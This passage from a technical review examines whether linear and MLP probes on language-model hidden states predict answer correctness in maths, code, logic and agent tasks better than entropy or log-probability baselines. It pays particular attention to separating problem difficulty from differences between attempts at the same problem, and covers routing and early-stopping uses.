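The earlier *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also found that a few statistics per layer can be more useful than a full hidden state. Liu, Jain and colleagues trained random forests on statistics from every layer, including the entropy and the chosen token's rank. In 11 of 12 comparisons on TriviaQA and MMLU, these forests had a higher AUROC than forests trained on the hidden state of the best single layer, but the hidden-state forests had higher accuracy in 6 of the 12. The final layer's entropy was among the most important features for every model, but forests that used only the inner layers did better than forests that used only the final layer.

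## Mathematics and code predicted before the model starts writing

The physics and arithmetic problems had answers of a few tokens, so the probability of the answer covered nearly everything that mattered. A solution to a competition problem or a programming task can take hundreds or thousands of tokens. Before the model starts writing, output probabilities are available only for the first token, and they describe only how the solution will begin.

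Suppose a model begins its solutions to two problems with "To" and gives that token a probability of 0.95 both times. Each solution has 20 steps, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time on one problem and 90% on the other, its success rates are 82% and 12%. The entropy of the first token may be the same for both problems.

The full set of first-token logits could still differ between the two problems in small ways that a probe can detect but entropy can't. Entropy still predicts poorly a little later in the response. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), entropy and length together had an AUROC of only 0.59 eight tokens into the reasoning, more than 0.21 below a probe's.

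### Success over repeated attempts

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which has settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. The maths problems came from GSM8K (school word problems) and three sets of competition problems (MATH, AMC and AIME). The programming tasks came from LiveCodeBench.

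Because the models sample their answers, the researchers let them try each problem $K$ times and took the share of right answers as the success rate:

$$\hat s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ is right}]$$

They used 50 attempts for the small Qwen models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B, to save money. If the true success rate is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with five. They also trained probes on yes-or-no labels: whether the greedy answer was right, whether the most common of five answers was right, and, for code, whether at least one of five programs passed the tests.

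The probes used the tokens that a chat format adds after the question, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers used validation questions to choose the layer and the token. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the words of the prompt, with extra weight on rare words, and another on the number of words. The maths figures in the table are AUROCs averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME.

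| Target | Model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, greedy answer | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Maths, most common of five | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
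| Code, any of five | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The linear probes did better than the text classifiers on maths, so they were using more than vocabulary. On code, the text classifier came within 0.05 of the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. This model solved only 14% of the tasks, and the wording of a task is apparently a good indication of whether the model solved it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report no AUROC for first-token entropy, log-probability or any other baseline computed from output probabilities, in the main text or the appendices. Their results show that success is partly predictable in advance, but not whether hidden states predict it better than output probabilities do.

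Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, compared a probe with agreement among sampled answers, though they also left out token probabilities. They trained a two-layer network on the hidden states at every token of a response, training each token's prediction to match the next token's and the last to match the actual result. At test time, they applied the network to the question alone. On MathVista, a set of maths questions about pictures, it had an AUROC of 0.861 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.787 for agreement and 0.513 for asking the model to judge the difficulty.

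### Reasoning effort and the choice of probe

For GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as reasoning effort rose from low to high, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The MLP probe's AUROC was still 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal survives extended reasoning, but in a form that a linear probe can no longer extract. The results for the separate datasets suggest a more ordinary explanation.

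| | MATH | GSM8K | AIME | AMC (not in the average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, low effort | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe, medium effort | 0.842 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.735 |
| Linear probe, high effort | 0.855 | 0.680 | 0.375 | 0.691 |
| MLP probe, high effort | 0.823 | 0.610 | 0.858 | 0.691 |

The MLP's advantage at high effort comes entirely from AIME, which had 30 test questions. The model got 28 right, which leaves 56 pairs of a success and a failure. The linear probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly and the MLP about 48. The MLP's overall lead of 0.76 to 0.64 therefore depends on how the probes ranked the two questions the model got wrong. On MATH and GSM8K, which together have thousands of test questions, the linear probe was better, and its average over these two datasets fell only from 0.81 to 0.77.

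The decline on AMC is harder to dismiss, since that test had 2,975 problems. (The AMC scores for the MLP match those of the linear probe to three decimals at every effort level, which looks like a copying error, so they don't help compare the two.) But the AMC probes had only 640 training problems. If the model did as well on these as on the test, it failed about 250 of them at low effort and about 100 at high effort, so the probe had far fewer failures to learn from at high effort. On MATH, with 6,000 training problems, the AUROC stayed near 0.85 at every effort level. The failures left at high effort may also be less predictable. Training on the same number of failures at each effort level would help separate the two explanations.

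When the target was the success rate on AMC, the MLP did worse than the linear probe. Its rank correlation with the true rates (1 means a perfect ordering, 0 means no relationship) was 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11 at the three effort levels, compared with 0.58, 0.50 and 0.40 for the linear probe. An MLP can closely approximate any weighted sum, so the hidden states can't be the cause of the difference. The MLP had 2,880 inputs and 256 units in its middle layer, which meant fitting over 700,000 weights to 640 examples.

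An MLP may also have little nonlinear information to find. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that the signal for correctness occupied only 3 to 8 dimensions across nine models, and that no nonlinear classifier improved on a linear one. Liang and Wang did report better results for an MLP on invented names, but the doubts already noted about their figures apply here too.

### Hard for students, hard for models

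The AMC problems come with difficulty scores based on the results of secondary-school students, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could train probes for both human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same problems. The linear probes' rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.87 for human difficulty and at best 0.64 for the model's success rate. It thus seems easier to predict from a model's hidden states what students find hard than what the model itself will get wrong.

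Some of this comes from the labels. Each human score is based on many students, but GPT-OSS's success rate on a problem is based on five attempts and can take only six values. At high effort, many problems probably tie for the highest success rate, and tied problems have no correct order for a probe to predict. The words of the problem alone also predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, so much of human difficulty may depend on topic.

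However, difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for humans. The correlation between the probe's estimate of how hard a problem is for the model and the students' scores dropped from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even problems it could solve reliably. In the same data, longer reasoning went with lower success, more clearly at high effort. Length therefore also helps predict failure, and their conclusion that it tracks human difficulty rather than the model's chance of failure seems too strong.

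In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with an output statistic before the model writes, but they used them to predict human-rated difficulty rather than the model's success. They trained a linear probe on the final layer at the last token of the prompt, using DeepMath, a set of mostly olympiad-style problems. The output statistic was the entropy of the first token. Both are computed from the same vector, so the gap between them can't be due to location. The remaining possible explanations are that the probe is trained on labels and that entropy compresses the logits into one number.

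Lee and colleagues also computed partial correlations, which measure how closely $x$ and $y$ are related once the part that $z$ can account for is gone:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

| Rank correlation with human-rated difficulty | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.820 |
| First-token entropy | 0.599 | 0.387 | 0.175 |
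| Probe, controlling for entropy, prompt length and topic | 0.100 | 0.427 | 0.291 |
| Entropy, controlling for the probe | 0.372 | 0.056 | −0.083 |

Qwen's remaining correlations, 0.372 for entropy and 0.100 for the probe, are not directly comparable, because the probe's figure reflects three controls and entropy's only one. The published numbers and the formula imply a correlation of about 0.5 between Qwen's probe and its entropy. Controlling for entropy alone would then leave the probe's correlation at about 0.79, so prompt length and topic must account for most of the fall to 0.100. For the other two models, the same calculation gives more than 0.8. The probe therefore contains a great deal of information that entropy lacks, and much of it is probably about which topics people rate as hard.

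Adding entropy did improve the probe for Qwen. This is possible even though the hidden state fully determines the entropy, because entropy is a nonlinear function of the hidden state and a linear probe can't compute it.

To find out whether the models use this information, Lee and colleagues strengthened or weakened the attention heads (the parallel units in a layer's attention) that were most sensitive to difficulty. In the DeepSeek model and Llama, a change meant to make hard problems look easier lowered a separately trained probe's difficulty estimate more than changing random heads did. In Qwen, changing random heads lowered the estimate more, by 0.370 compared with 0.135. The evidence that certain heads are dedicated to difficulty is therefore mixed.

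### Sending each problem to a suitable model

A prediction made before the model writes has an obvious use, which is to save money by sending easy problems to cheap models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two 7B models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. For a problem $x$, their router picks the option with the highest

$$\hat p_i(x) - \lambda\,\hat c_i$$

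where $\hat p_i$ is the probe's estimate of success, $\hat c_i$ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has an estimated success of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has 0.95 and 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the scores are 0.79 and 0.85, so the problem goes to the expensive model. With $\lambda = 0.2$ they are 0.78 and 0.75, and it goes to the cheap one.

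The table gives results for the 5,000 test problems in MATH. Every option answers five times and submits its most common answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, for every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, for every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router based on agreement among answers | 92.4% | $77.88 |
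| Router with perfect foresight | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The researchers report that the router matches the accuracy of the high-effort setting while saving about 70% of the cost. Their figures support this, but using medium effort for everything saves about as much and is only 0.6 percentage points less accurate than high effort. The router is 0.7 points more accurate than that simpler policy and costs slightly more. It does best when set to ignore cost, where it is more accurate than any one option used for everything. It had little to gain on GSM8K, because the cheap Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already as accurate as GPT-OSS at high effort.

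The router based on agreement is the study's only comparison with anything taken from outputs. Its confidence in an option is one minus the entropy of the five answers, divided by the largest value that entropy can have:

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

If four of five answers agree, the entropy is 0.50 and the confidence is 1 − 0.50/1.61 = 0.69. This router's cost comes from having all five options answer every problem five times before it chooses. It was more accurate than the probe router on GSM8K (95.8% against 94.5%), but the probe router could do better on MATH. Neither comparison involves token probabilities.

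### Will the program pass its tests?

Code is convenient for this research because a program either passes its tests or fails them, so no one has to judge the wording. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that both token probabilities and models' ratings of their own code were generally badly calibrated, though rescaling them on labelled examples helped somewhat. Badly calibrated scores can still rank correct programs above incorrect ones.

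In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model passed 40.1% of them on the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks the model would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881 averaged over 50 random splits. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training data in each split.

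Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might simply have been detecting long prompts. To correct for this, Di Cicco fitted each of the 2,560 numbers $h_j$ in the hidden state to the number of prompt tokens $n$:

$$h_j = a_j + b_j\,n + r_j$$

He then trained a new probe on the remainders $r_j$, which have no linear relation to length in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result.

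Length is a weak baseline, however. On LiveCodeBench tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Lugoloobi and colleagues' length classifier scored 0.64, while their classifier based on the prompt's words scored 0.86. Di Cicco used a different model, but correcting for wording might well have lowered his probe's score more than correcting for length did. He also limited each program to 1,024 tokens. Some failures may be programs that were cut off at this limit, so the probe may partly predict how long the solution will be. He tested only one model and did not test any output statistics.

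Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how much the prediction improves as the model writes the program. He collected ten responses per task from four models and trained classifiers on the final layer at four positions, the earliest being the first token of the response. BigCodeBench tasks, unlike those in LiveCodeBench, require calls to external libraries.

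| Position of the hidden state | LiveCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder | mean of four models | BigCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder | mean of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the response | 0.863 | 0.814 | 0.646 | 0.630 |
| First token of the code | 0.880 | 0.853 | 0.593 | 0.619 |
| Last token of the code | 0.903 | 0.877 | 0.684 | 0.673 |
| Last token of the response | 0.900 | 0.866 | 0.675 | 0.673 |

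For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a classifier scored 0.863 at the first token, and access to the whole program added only 0.04. At the first token, the classifier can hardly distinguish between ten responses to the same task, so its score must come mainly from differences between tasks. Those differences are easy to exploit on LiveCodeBench because it mixes easy, medium and hard tasks in roughly equal parts. Klassert attributes the lower scores on BigCodeBench to its short instructions and its reliance on libraries.

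Klassert excluded methods based on output probabilities and used entropy only to choose which hidden states to keep. Choosing them by entropy didn't help. A classifier that followed the hidden states through the program had an AUROC of 0.896 when it kept the low-entropy tokens and 0.877 when it kept the high-entropy ones, compared with 0.903 from the last code token alone.

Klassert compared his classifier with published methods that recalibrate confidence scores for code, using the Brier skill score. This is the fraction by which a predictor reduces the Brier score obtained by always predicting the overall success rate. The classifier scored 0.589 and the best recalibration method 0.468. But the data included responses with no program, which a classifier at the last token of a response can easily recognise. On Klassert's own data, without such responses, the classifier scored 0.481.

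A direct comparison with log-probability is available only for code that has already been written. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) took pairs of a correct and an incorrect program for the same task, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and extracted the main direction in which the differences vary. They scored each new program by its position along this direction. This score was better at picking the correct program out of several than log-probability per token or the model's stated confidence. With four candidates, its best accuracy was between 41% and 63%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

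In one example, where the task is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, CodeLlama 7B gave a higher log-probability to a wrong program, which goes through the odd positions, than to the right one. A language model wrote the wrong program, while the right one is the benchmark's reference solution. Language models may well assign higher probability to code in their own style, whether or not it works. The pairs used to find the direction had the same difference in origin, so the direction could partly separate reference solutions from generated ones.

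Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove such differences. They planted small bugs in correct programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, so that the programs in each pair differed only in the bug. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated these pairs with high accuracy, but this success did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. They also tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, data and model, and found that the best prompt, position and model changed from one benchmark to the other.

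## Signals during reasoning and across repeated attempts

Once a model starts to reason, each new token comes with a new hidden state and new output probabilities, so a predictor can use the attempt as well as the problem. A predictor could score well because it detects when an attempt is going wrong, or only because it recognises hard problems. Most of the experiments on maths and code can't distinguish these explanations, because they compare successes and failures from different problems.

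### The first tokens of reasoning

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David trained linear probes on the final layer of Qwen3-8B while it worked on 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. The probes used the last four tokens at each of ten points between token 4 and token 512. Their AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens. A baseline that used entropy and length scored 0.59 at eight tokens, and it trailed the probes most at about 32 tokens, by 0.39. Length can hardly have helped the baseline, since all responses have the same length at a given cutoff.

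The mix of easy and hard problems could account for much of the probe's score. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the problems in the easy half and 32.1% of those in the hard half. At those rates, a predictor that used only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe also worked within each half, scoring 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones after four tokens, but problems within a half still differ in difficulty.

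A second concern is the limit of 512 tokens per response, which is short for a reasoning model. According to the sample sizes, 566 responses reached the limit, and the success rates imply about 620 failures. If most of the responses that reached the limit ended without an answer, most of the failures were unfinished solutions, and the probe may largely have predicted solution length.

David used leakage controls to keep visible answers out of the text the probe read, though he notes that subtler cues, such as parts of a number, could remain. These controls don't address difficulty or the token limit. He also used only one dataset, one prompt template and the last layer.

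### Stopping once an answer looks right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then check it or try another method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge these intermediate answers. They split each piece of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. The probes used the final-layer hidden state at the end of each part. They allowed the probes to be MLPs, but their search often selected a linear probe.

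Across six models and four datasets, most probes had AUROCs above 0.7. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, with a calibration error of 0.03, but only 0.67 on a set of logic questions. Calibration matters because the researchers used the probe's score to decide when the model should stop. With a threshold of 0.85, a model whose successive answers score 0.40, 0.70 and 0.91 stops at the third answer and returns it.

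On MATH, this threshold cut token use by about 24%, and accuracy was 88.2% compared with 88.6% for full reasoning, a difference of about two problems on a test set of roughly 500. A threshold of 0.90 cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared the probe with a rule that always stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. With similar token use, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy and the fixed rule about 82.5%.

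The savings don't show that hidden states are better than output probabilities for this purpose, since the fixed rule uses neither. They also don't prove that the probe can distinguish a right answer from an earlier wrong one on the same problem, because a probe that detected only difficulty could save tokens by accepting the first answer to every easy problem.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) lists several stopping rules that use the probability or entropy of a provisional answer, and others that use hidden states. The paper gets provisional answers by interrupting the model's reasoning and asking for one. In one of its examples, Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens about how old Allen will be in ten years, given that Allen's and Darrell's ages are in the ratio 11 to 7 and add up to 162.

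| Reasoning tokens before the interruption | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, so the second half of the reasoning did not change the answer. But a rule that stopped after two matching answers would have returned 99, Allen's current age.

Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on the provisional answers and their probabilities, so it is a trained output statistic. On average, over 15 combinations of model and task, it saved 22.7% of the tokens, compared with 20.5% for cutting every question off after the same number of tokens. The difference varied widely. When at most 5% of questions were allowed to turn from right to wrong, the classifier saved 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed token limit for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, but 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro.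 When they calibrated a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, it exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs.

Stopping rules based on untrained output statistics can also end reasoning too soon. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that the first provisional answer with a confidence above 0.95 was wrong 44% of the time, averaged over 25 combinations of model and benchmark. The first answer given three times in a row was wrong 64% of the time. These figures overstate the harm done by stopping because they include problems the model would have got wrong anyway. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe on hidden states predicted which option of a multiple-choice question was right. Stopping when the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance. The tasks and models differ too much to compare this reduction with the others.

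### Hard problems and failed attempts

Researchers need several attempts at the same problem to separate its difficulty from what happens in a particular attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from Django, a software project. An agent (a model that works in steps and uses tools) tried each task ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other once.

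Suppose a predictor ignores everything that happens during an attempt, and gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. A pair earns half a point if the predictor gave both attempts the same chance.

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
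| First task | Second task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| First task | First task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Second task | Second task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Second task | First task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **90** |

The AUROC over all attempts is 0.90, but within either task it is exactly 0.5. In general, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

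Here $w$ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, $w$ is 0.18 and the predictor correctly ranks 81 of the 82 pairs from different problems, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

With hundreds of problems, $w$ becomes tiny, and it was below 0.0007 in the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed. At that value, if a predictor went from guessing to ranking attempts perfectly within each task, its overall AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004, as long as its ranking across tasks stayed the same. With one attempt per problem, as in David's experiment, $w$ is zero, so the overall AUROC includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

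Hidden states contain much more information about a question's topic and difficulty than entropy does. A probe on hidden states can therefore beat entropy by a wide margin on a mixed set of problems, even if neither distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

### The early signal within single problems

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reconstructed David's probe with data that allow this check, consisting of 256 responses by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut scored one probe both on a mixed sample from all the problems and within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare.

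| Tokens of reasoning | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC over all problems | 0.849 | 0.678 | 0.586 | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.547 |
| AUROC within problems | 0.496 | 0.481 | 0.495 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the hidden-state probe's overall score nearly matched David's 0.84, but its score within problems was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), no better than chance. A probe trained on entropy and token probabilities scored 0.647 overall and 0.490 within problems. The hidden-state probe's overall lead of 0.20 therefore came from differences between problems.

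Problem difficulty alone can produce a very high AUROC. When Bulut scored each response by how often the model's other 255 responses to the same problem were correct, the overall AUROC was 0.981. The same method reached 0.873 on a larger set of responses by DeepSeek-R1, although 92% of the problems in that set had only one other response.

The reconstruction's results differ from the original's after the first few tokens. David's probe stayed near 0.8 for about 100 tokens, but Bulut's performed close to chance by token 16. The two studies used different models and different token limits (512 and about 32,000). If many of David's failures were solutions cut off by the token limit, his probe could have kept its high score by detecting signs of a long solution.

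Bulut also looked for a signal that a probe trained on mixed problems might miss. To remove the average differences between problems from the training data, he subtracted each problem's average hidden state from those of its responses and trained a new probe on the remainders. Within problems, this probe scored 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) after 32. Separate probes for each problem did well after four tokens on only three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. The model rarely failed on these three. On two of them, its failed responses were a sixth to a quarter as long as its successful ones, apparently because it had answered without reasoning first.

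These results concern the start of a response. Zhang and colleagues probed hidden states just after an answer appeared, which may contain more information about the attempt. Bulut predicts that their scores would also shrink substantially when measured among attempts at the same problem, but he didn't test this.

### Two answers to the same logic question

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found more of a signal among attempts at the same question, though it depends on the task. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin's main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. The probe used hidden states from three of the layers on all four runs, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning.

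The questions were synthetic logic problems answered True, False or Unknown. An earlier version of the test cut each answer off just before the line with the final answer, but an audit found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then. For the new test, Kirin kept only answers in which an automatic detector found no conclusion within 48 tokens. The table compares the probe with log-probabilities alone and with log-probabilities plus six facts about the question, such as its length and number of proof steps.

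| Comparison | Baseline | Baseline's AUROC | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, across questions | Log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Second set, across questions | Log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 |
| Second set, across questions | Log-probabilities and question facts | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Second set, within questions | Log-probabilities and question facts | 0.52 | 0.740 |

Across questions, the probe lost its lead when the baseline included the six facts. Adding the hidden states to this stronger baseline raised its AUROC by 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.109. Whether the interval included zero depended on how the software broke ties when splitting the questions into groups, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 random versions of the split. The baseline also had an unfair advantage because one of the six facts was the correct option, which Kirin included because the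 hidden states contained it too.

On this task, the hidden-state probe still outperformed the output-statistics baseline when comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which controls for question difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%. The baseline did so in 52%, which is close to chance.

The lead over output statistics could come from information that is also in the visible text. A simple classifier on the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, and DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, ranked 72% correctly. Output statistics can miss this information because log-probabilities measure how likely the words were without accounting for their meaning.

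The probe may have detected how early the conclusion appears in an answer. In 78% of pairs from the second set, the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, a small sample of 52 pairs.

The result also didn't clearly carry over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K, and 57% of 102 pairs with a related model on the logic questions. Both intervals include 50%. The early probe's advantage is that it is available before all four sampled answers to a question are complete. When Kirin waited for all four, the probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included their agreement, length and confidence.

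### Ranking programs for the same task

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) scored every predictor by comparing attempts at the same problem. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The models wrote short Python programs, and the researchers kept only the tasks where some attempts passed the tests and others failed.

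Their probe is the difference between the average hidden states of passing and failing attempts, and an attempt's score is its position along this direction. They first subtracted each task's average, then trained the probe on some tasks and tested it on others. The hidden states come from completed programs, so the probe checks a finished attempt rather than predicting how an unfinished one will end.

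| Model | Tasks | Probe | Output statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B (diffusion) | 19 | 0.842 | Token entropy: 0.838 |
| | | | Log-probability with the program masked: 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (left to right) | 56 | 0.677 | Log-probability of the program: 0.703 |

When attempts at the same task were compared, so that difficulty was constant, the hidden states still separated good attempts from bad ones, but no better than the output probabilities did. For DiffuCoder, each of the 19 tasks had five attempts, which gives four or six pairs of a pass and a failure. Reordering one pair would change the average across tasks by about 0.01, which is more than the probe's lead over entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the log-probability did slightly better than the probe.

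The comparison favoured the probe because it used labels, which the output statistics did not, and because Miglani and colleagues chose its best layer using the same scores they report. They don't claim that any of the differences are statistically significant, because their method for computing intervals mishandled repeated tasks.

The probe probably detects more than style. The researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and tested whether the probe could separate versions that passed from versions that failed. DiffuCoder's probe scored 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. The researchers didn't report how well entropy separated these versions.

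The two output statistics did much better here than log-probabilities did on Kirin's logic questions. One likely reason is that they cover a complete program, where the model can be uncertain about a wrong token at many points, while the log-probabilities cover only the first 48 tokens of a logic answer, which often just restate the question.

### Agents that try the same task ten times

Agents can work for many steps before anyone knows whether they have succeeded, so an early warning could save a lot of computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether hidden states provide one, using recordings of two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each attempting the same 500 software tasks ten times. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last token the agent had written after one, three, five and ten turns, and tested them on new tasks.

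Within tasks, the probes' average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only one combination of layer and turn differed significantly from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen. For Laguna, they also trained a baseline on three measures of how far the attempt had got: the number of tokens, its logarithm and the number of turns.

| | After 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 5 turns | After 10 turns |
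|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length baseline's lead over the best probe, across all tasks | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.055 | 0.029 |

The length baseline, which used only three numbers, predicted failure better than the 2,048 hidden-state values did. But among attempts at the same task it scored only 0.502 to 0.503, so length mostly reflects which task the agent is working on. The hidden states contained the same kind of information, since probes could recover an attempt's length almost perfectly, as well as which software project the task came from.

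Once difficulty is removed, these hidden states help very little, if at all. The Laguna data had enough attempts to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but could easily have missed one of 0.53. The researchers also excluded Laguna's longest attempts to save memory, and they trained the probes on mixed tasks, which rewards learning about difficulty. They didn't test entropy or log-probability, so the experiment compares hidden states only with length.

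An agent's behaviour during an attempt may predict success better in later turns and for weaker agents. For a group of Llama 3 agents, predictors based on visible behaviour, such as error messages and repeated actions, had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. In a separate comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

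Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, reached a more favourable conclusion about early probes. Their agents, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. From the first round, probes on hidden states predicted failure as well as a competing classifier did at its best, two or three rounds later. The classifier had the same labels as the probes and used the log-probability and length of the agent's actions and the number of error messages. In the best case, stopping attempts that the probe predicted would fail saved 60.2% of the tokens while letting about 90% of the successful attempts finish.

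However, the competing classifier had no access to the task, while the hidden states presumably contain much information about it. Ruan and colleagues tested on unfamiliar tasks, so the probe couldn't have memorised them, but it could still have recognised which ones were hard. Since their scores compare attempts across tasks, the probe's lead could come from information about the task's difficulty, about the attempt, or about both. Their small models may also fail in more obvious ways than stronger agents do.

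A predictor of difficulty can still save computation, but it is better suited to choosing tasks than to stopping attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the recorded attempts with a fixed budget of two million tokens. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53 with Qwen, while favouring tasks with a high expected success rate relative to their token use solved 162. In a similar replay with Laguna, they added a monitor that stopped attempts after five turns if their visible behaviour suggested failure. This brought no improvement, and they estimated that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 for early stopping to help.

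## Medical questions and the test of unfamiliar data

Most of the probes so far were trained on one set of questions and tested on new questions of the same kind. In practice, a user may have labels only for a different kind of question from the ones they want to check. For example, a hospital might want to check answers to doctors' shorthand notes with a probe trained on exam questions, because those come with answers.

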